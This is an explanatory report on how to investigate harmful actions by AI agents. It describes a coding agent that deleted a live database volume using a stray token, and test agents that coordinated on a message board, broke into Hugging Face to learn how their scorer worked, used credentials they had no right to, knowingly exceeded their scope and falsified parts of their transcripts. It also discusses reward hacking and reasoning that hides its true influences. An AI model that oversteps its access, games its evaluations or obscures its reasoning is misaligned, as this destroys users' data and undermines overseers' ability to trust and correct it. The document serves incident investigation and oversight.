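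Training a model to confess can also make its confessions less informative. Their value depends on how often it confesses to things it didn't do. Li and colleagues measured overall detection with the F1 score, which combines the share of hidden objectives that the model admitted with the share of its admissions that were true. A perfect score is 1, and the trained model scored 0.98. With a false-admission rate of 1%, this means it admitted about 97% of its hidden objectives:

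likelihood ratio = 0.97 / 0.01 = 97

This is strong evidence that the model had a hidden objective. But the comparison was with runs where the model had nothing to confess. Someone investigating a deletion needs to compare deliberate harm with accidental harm, and an agent that can see the damage it caused could make false admissions much more often.

Suppose, using invented figures, that an ordinary agent says "I did it deliberately" after 30% of its deliberate harmful acts and 3% of its accidents. It is then 10 times as likely to confess to a deliberate act as to an accident. After training, it confesses to 95% of deliberate acts but also to 60% of accidents, because it has learned that admissions are rewarded. It is now only about 1.6 times as likely to confess to a deliberate act. The trained agent admits far more of its deliberate acts, but each confession is much weaker evidence of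 intent.

*Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), a study of agents that try to influence one another, suggests that models sometimes confess to lies they did not tell. After each conversation, the researchers asked an agent whether it had said anything it believed to be false, and if so, what. In 2,768 conversations, the agent admitted to a falsehood although an automatic check had found none. The researchers rechecked the statements the agent listed, and in 1,973 of these conversations (71%) they found no verifiable falsehood among them. Some of these admissions may have been about lies that nobody could verify, but others were probably false confessions.

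The researchers suggest treating the false claims that an agent acknowledges as a minimum estimate of deliberate deception. That works only if the agent can distinguish what it believed when it made a claim from what it has realised since. If it made an honest mistake and later recognised it, it might list the claim as one it had known was false.

Researchers could directly measure how often a confession-trained agent makes false admissions about accidents. They could give the agent a folder that has a misleading name but contains files still in use, check from its recorded reasoning that it mistook the files for temporary ones, and let it delete them. They could then count how often it claimed to have known what the folder contained.

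## Weighing an explanation against the record of an incident

The PocketOS agent's statement contains at least five claims, each of which would need to be checked against different records. Some matter much more than others for deciding whether the agent meant to cause the loss.

### The PocketOS statement, claim by claim

The agent told Crane that it hadn't verified anything, hadn't checked whether other environments shared the volume, and hadn't read Railway's documentation. Logs can settle these claims because any check would have involved a command or a page request. According to *Accessing the Full Agent Transcript in Cursor*, a thread on Cursor's support forum, the transcript files record each tool an agent uses and the details it supplies. Railway's own log should also show whether anyone used the stray token to look up the volume before the deletion. If neither record contains a lookup,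 the agent was right that it checked nothing. It might still have known how Railway's volumes work, since a model can learn that from its training text.

The agent also wrote that Crane had never asked it to delete anything. Crane can check this by rereading his own messages, and he says that the agent acted entirely on its own initiative. But his post doesn't include the instructions he gave, and an outsider would want to see them, because a request to "start staging afresh", for example, would give an agent a reason to delete something.

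If the agent deleted the volume "to 'fix' the credential mismatch," as it claimed, it did so deliberately, as a means to a repair. A log can make this claim more plausible by showing that the credential error came just before the search for a token, but can't confirm it. Investigators could confirm it by rerunning the task on an imitation of Railway's service, with the mismatch repaired in half of the runs. If the agent deleted the volume just as often without the mismatch, it must have had another reason, such as clearing out storage.

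Crane's account may not be independent support for the agent's explanation, because he wrote his post after reading the agent's reply and may have taken the motive from it. Like the agent, he writes that it decided to "fix" the problem by deleting a volume, and he puts the same quotation marks around "fix". The Blaze then repeated the explanation from Crane's post. Unless Crane saw the motive in an earlier record, all three accounts of it come from the agent's reply.

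The agent's statement that it guessed the deletion would affect only staging matters most for judging intent. If that is true, the loss of the live data was an accident. But the word "guessed" isn't much help, because the reply begins by quoting a rule against guessing and may have taken the word from there. The word could also describe very different states of mind. The agent may have believed that the volume belonged to staging, never considered what else depended on it, or suspected that it held live data and deleted it anyway. The last of these comes close to knowingly accepting the harm.

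The best clue is probably the volume's ID. The command that Crane published identifies the volume only by a string of letters and digits, with no mention of staging or production. The agent must have found that string somewhere, perhaps in a settings file or a list of volumes. The agent's claim would be hard to believe if the surrounding text labeled the volume "production", but a "staging" label would have given it a reason for its mistake. Cursor's transcript files may not show which label the agent saw, because they omit tool outputs, but the file containing the ID might still be in Crane's project. A rerun could also test whether the agent stops when it finds a note stating that the volume serves live customers.

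"I violated every principle I was given" is a judgment that anyone with the rules and the log could reach. The agent could have written it whether it wanted the data destroyed or never foresaw the loss, so the statement has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and is little evidence of intent either way.

Crane published the command and the agent's later statement, but not what the agent wrote between the credential error and the deletion. He may never have had the full text. A reply in the Cursor thread explains that some model providers replace parts of the recorded reasoning with a placeholder. *Transcripts no longer exported in full*, another thread on the forum, mentions that providers return only a summary of a model's extended reasoning. Even a summary might show whether the agent thought it was deleting a staging volume.

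On the public evidence, the agent most likely destroyed the live data by accident. Abdelwahab confirmed that it deleted a production volume, but Crane had it working in staging, and nothing suggests that destroying customers' bookings would have helped it. That conclusion depends more on the circumstances than on the confession. The agent almost certainly deleted the volume itself deliberately, since it found a token and sent a command whose only function was to delete.

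### How investigators studied the Hugging Face attack

The investigators of a much larger incident had plenty of the agents' reasoning from the time but no confession. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can use a particular weakness to break into a program. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 communicated through an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack.

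In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe what they found during six days at OpenAI's offices. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies how to prevent AI systems from causing harm. They accepted no fee but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove confidential material from their report, and they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They also acknowledge that in some judgement calls they considered the risk that companies might stop inviting outsiders in.

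OpenAI gave the investigators the contents of the message board and, eventually, about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full recorded reasoning. An earlier selection of about 285 transcripts covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI then supplied a larger set, found with a simple search for agents that used the board. To check this set, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had sent them. They found the exact action behind 93 and traced six more to an agent. Readers who have only the excerpts an owner chooses to publish can't make a check like this.

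The investigators couldn't question the model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said its own researchers couldn't access it either. The other agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was still available, but Wijk and colleagues don't report asking it why it had taken part. They spoke in some depth to nine OpenAI researchers, and relied on what the agents had written while working as evidence of the agents' motives.

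### What the agents wrote while they were attacking

Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and within hours they had worked out how to produce the required answers without doing the tasks. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI's scoring software would have accepted those answers. But the agents had read a paper about the test and wrongly concluded that the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

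An investigator who had only a list of the agents' commands might have concluded that they were stealing answers. Their reasoning and messages show that they held a false belief, which made answers alone seem useless to them.

The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during its peak hour of recruitment and label each agent with one or more motives. It labeled 97 agents as interested in the scorer, 89 as interested in solutions or records of other attempts, 66 as wanting shared resources or credentials, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. When it had to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose understanding the scorer for about 60% and finding solutions or other attempts for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues warn that these two motives were often hard to separate and that they had no time to check the labels carefully.

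The evidence that agents knew they were exceeding their instructions is more direct. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," meaning Hugging Face's infrastructure. Another acknowledged that the attack was "outside intended scope" but decided to continue because its task was impossible and other agents were doing the same. The investigators checked between 10 and 30 transcripts and found no agent that had concluded the attack was an intended part of its task.

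A few agents held back. One called the attack malicious and did not take part. Another decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risk, but kept using credentials it had no right to use. Across all the transcripts, no agent alerted a human, and only three to six considered it.

Agents that wrote such things could not credibly claim later that they had misunderstood the instruction. By Ward and colleagues' definition, they also intended the break-in, because it was a means of learning about the scorer. It doesn't follow that they wanted to harm Hugging Face. If they foresaw disruption to the company and carried on, they knowingly accepted it.

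A rerun could test the main motive. If agents attacked because they thought the scorer would reject their answers, then agents told that only the answer counted should submit it and stop. Wijk and colleagues report no such test, and they couldn't have run one because they had no access to the main model.

The investigators call their answers preliminary and say they are less confident about this incident than about simpler ones that people can investigate by hand. The transcripts were so long that the investigators left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which made errors that they sometimes took a long time to notice. It tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, it didn't make clear that an agent had been deceptive in giving a harmful change a harmless-sounding description. Other copies of GPT-5.6 Sol had joined the attack, and the investigators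 can't rule out that the model misled them, though they didn't catch it lying. Agents had also falsified small parts of at least 7% of the transcripts, but OpenAI says that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see.

These limits affect the percentages more than the finding that agents knew the attack wasn't allowed. Mislabelled transcripts could easily turn 60% into 45%, but they couldn't explain direct quotations in which agents acknowledge that they lack permission.

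### OpenAI's explanation of how training contributed

OpenAI's technical report on the incident presents the attack mainly as an attempt to find solutions to the test, whereas Wijk and colleagues think learning about the scorer mattered more. The accounts overlap because many agents had both motives, but they suggest different remedies. Keeping solutions off the internet would remove the motive that OpenAI describes but would not make agents less curious about the scorer.

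OpenAI also investigated how the model had come to behave this way, a question outside the scope it had agreed with Wijk and colleagues. It found cases in which training had rewarded similar behaviour. One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it gained access to the original, copied it and was rewarded. Another had to set the time on a social media post, which its tools didn't allow, so it took control of the machine to change the time and was also rewarded.

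OpenAI reviewed the recorded reasoning from one of the training runs behind the main model and found that agents probed systems outside their task more often as training went on. Serious cases of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, also rose sharply.

This explanation is of the policy, and an agent's account of its motives probably couldn't provide it. An agent can write that it wants to understand the scorer, but its context window doesn't contain the training episodes that made it likely to break into another company's systems to do so. OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but a rise during training doesn't prove that the rewards caused the attack. To test that, researchers would have to train a similar model without rewarding cheating and see whether it behaved better.

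Evidence other than the agents' statements points to the importance of the impossible tasks. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model in OpenAI's evaluations, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that agents could be more likely to join in when it let them reason for longer.

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises systems outside its task. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI uses in its products. This is good evidence that the behaviour depends on the setting, but OpenAI changed the instructions and the software together, so the comparison doesn't show which made the difference. OpenAI, which has an interest in reassuring its customers, calls the incident "an outlier scenario". Wijk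 and colleagues had agreed not to examine whether it was part of a broader pattern.

### How far to trust recorded reasoning

Both accounts of the attack depend heavily on recorded reasoning, and models don't always write down what influences them. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions and examined cases in which the hint changed a model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only about 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%. Both models are now old, but the experiment shows why an investigator shouldn't conclude much when the recorded reasoning doesn't mention a possible influence.

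Suppose a model mentions a hint in 25% of the cases where it uses one and never mentions a hint that it ignores. If its reasoning doesn't mention the hint, the likelihood ratio for having used it is:

likelihood ratio = P(silent given used) / P(silent given not used) = 0.75 / 1 = 0.75

If the model's reasoning didn't mention the hint, an investigator who began with even odds would still think there was a 43% chance that the model had used it. If the reasoning did mention it, the investigator could be nearly certain. Similarly, a line such as "this volume holds live data" would be strong evidence that the PocketOS agent foresaw the loss, but the absence of such a line would be only weak evidence that it didn't.

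The agents in the Hugging Face transcripts wrote incriminating lines, and there are good reasons to take those lines seriously. Nobody had accused the agents of anything yet, so they weren't making excuses. Wijk and colleagues also found that agents that tried to mislead the scorer about their actions didn't try to disguise their reasoning, perhaps because they didn't expect the scorer to read it. The agents also acted on what they wrote, and one that wrote about finding a way into Hugging Face usually went on to look for one.

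A reason in the transcript can still be a rationalisation. The agent that said it continued because its peers were doing the same might have continued without them. Researchers could test this by rerunning its task with no other agents on the board. The agents' reasoning was also so clipped that the investigators sometimes couldn't tell what it meant. Other readers have even less evidence, because OpenAI allowed the published report to quote only thirty passages of reasoning word for word, and the rest are paraphrases.

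Recorded reasoning may become less useful if other models' reasoning becomes as terse as that of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI described in September 2026 as harder to monitor. If a model revealed a real influence on its actions only 5% of the time, to take an invented figure, an investigator could have a complete transcript and still learn almost nothing about its motives. Finding no mention of a suspected influence would lower the probability that it was real only from 50% to 49%.

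### Which evidence to trust most

Logs are the best evidence of what happened in a particular incident, especially logs kept on systems that the agent can't alter. Railway's record of the deletion request is better evidence than Cursor's transcript, which was on a machine that the agent could use. Logs show what the agent did and in what order, and if they include the results of its commands, they also show what information it had received. Investigators can use them to disprove an explanation, but can seldom tell from them what the agent's purpose was.

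Recorded reasoning comes next because the agent wrote it during the run that caused the harm, before knowing the outcome. It can reveal a false belief, as it did in the Hugging Face attack. An investigator should give much more weight to what the reasoning contains than to what it leaves out. The investigator should also get the full text where possible, since a provider's summary may omit an important sentence.

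Reruns are the best way to learn whether a particular factor affected what the agent did. They rank below recorded reasoning only because they test a copy of the incident. The rebuilt project may differ from the original, the company may have withdrawn the model, or the original run may have been a rare exception. Reruns are more useful than anything the agent wrote if the owner wants to know what the model is likely to do next time.

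Internal measurements could in principle show that an agent recognised a folder as live data, even if the agent never wrote this down. In Anthropic's study of the leaked answer, such measurements helped distinguish an accidental breach from a deliberate cover-up. But outsiders can rarely take them, and researchers have to interpret what each pattern represents. For now, the measurements are most useful for choosing between explanations that fit the logs equally well.

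The agent's later explanations come last because it produces them after learning the outcome, often for someone who is upset, and can read the same transcript as everyone else. Nguyen and colleagues' tests showed that a disavowal can be very weak evidence. If an explanation only repeats a line from the recorded reasoning, an investigator shouldn't count it as a second piece of evidence. But an explanation can suggest what to check. For example, the PocketOS agent's claim about staging is the reason to find out where it got the volume's ID.

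### How to question an agent

The owner should save everything before asking the agent anything, including the full session, the project files, the exact version of the model and its standing instructions. If customers can wait, the owner should also save these before restoring a backup, because on some platforms restoring erases the conversation. Some records are available only if the owner has arranged for them in advance. Cursor's transcript files, for example, omit the results of commands, so a reply in *Accessing the Full Agent Transcript in Cursor* suggests a script that logs each result as it arrives. A company that stores a dangerous model and restricts access to it, as OpenAI did, could still let investigators run supervised tests on the stored copy.

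It is best to question copies of the session and ask each copy only one thing, since an agent can read its earlier answers.

The question shouldn't suggest a cause or a verdict, and "Why did you panic and delete our database?" suggests both. A neutral question, such as "What did you expect this command to affect?", gives the owner an answer to compare with the record. The owner should ask about each important step, including how the agent found the token and what it thought the token was for. Asking the same question about some harmless commands also helps, because the agent then can't tell from the question alone that one of the commands went wrong.

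Hindsight is harder to remove, but an owner can copy the session and end the copy just after the agent issued the deletion command, before any result came back. The agent then doesn't know about any damage, so if it says that the command will affect only staging, it isn't making an excuse for the loss. It may still be working out a likely answer from the transcript.

One answer isn't enough, because the same session can produce different explanations. Suppose an owner asks 20 copies of the agent what they expected, and 14 say that only staging would be affected. If the owner asked many more copies, the share giving that answer could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 85%. Repeating the question shows how stable the answer is, but an agent can give the same wrong answer every time.

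The owner can give the same transcript and question to a model from another company to test whether the agent's answer adds anything to the transcript. If both models answer "only staging" about equally often, the agent's answer is no better than an outsider's reading. If the agent gives that answer in 16 of 20 copies and the other model in 4 of 20, the agent may be drawing on something from its earlier state, or the two models may just answer such questions differently. A closely related model makes a better control because it is more likely to share the agent's general tendencies in answering.

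The owner can also ask a few copies of the agent about something it never did, such as "Why did you open the billing file?" If a copy apologises for opening the file, the agent would probably have apologised for the deletion whatever caused it.
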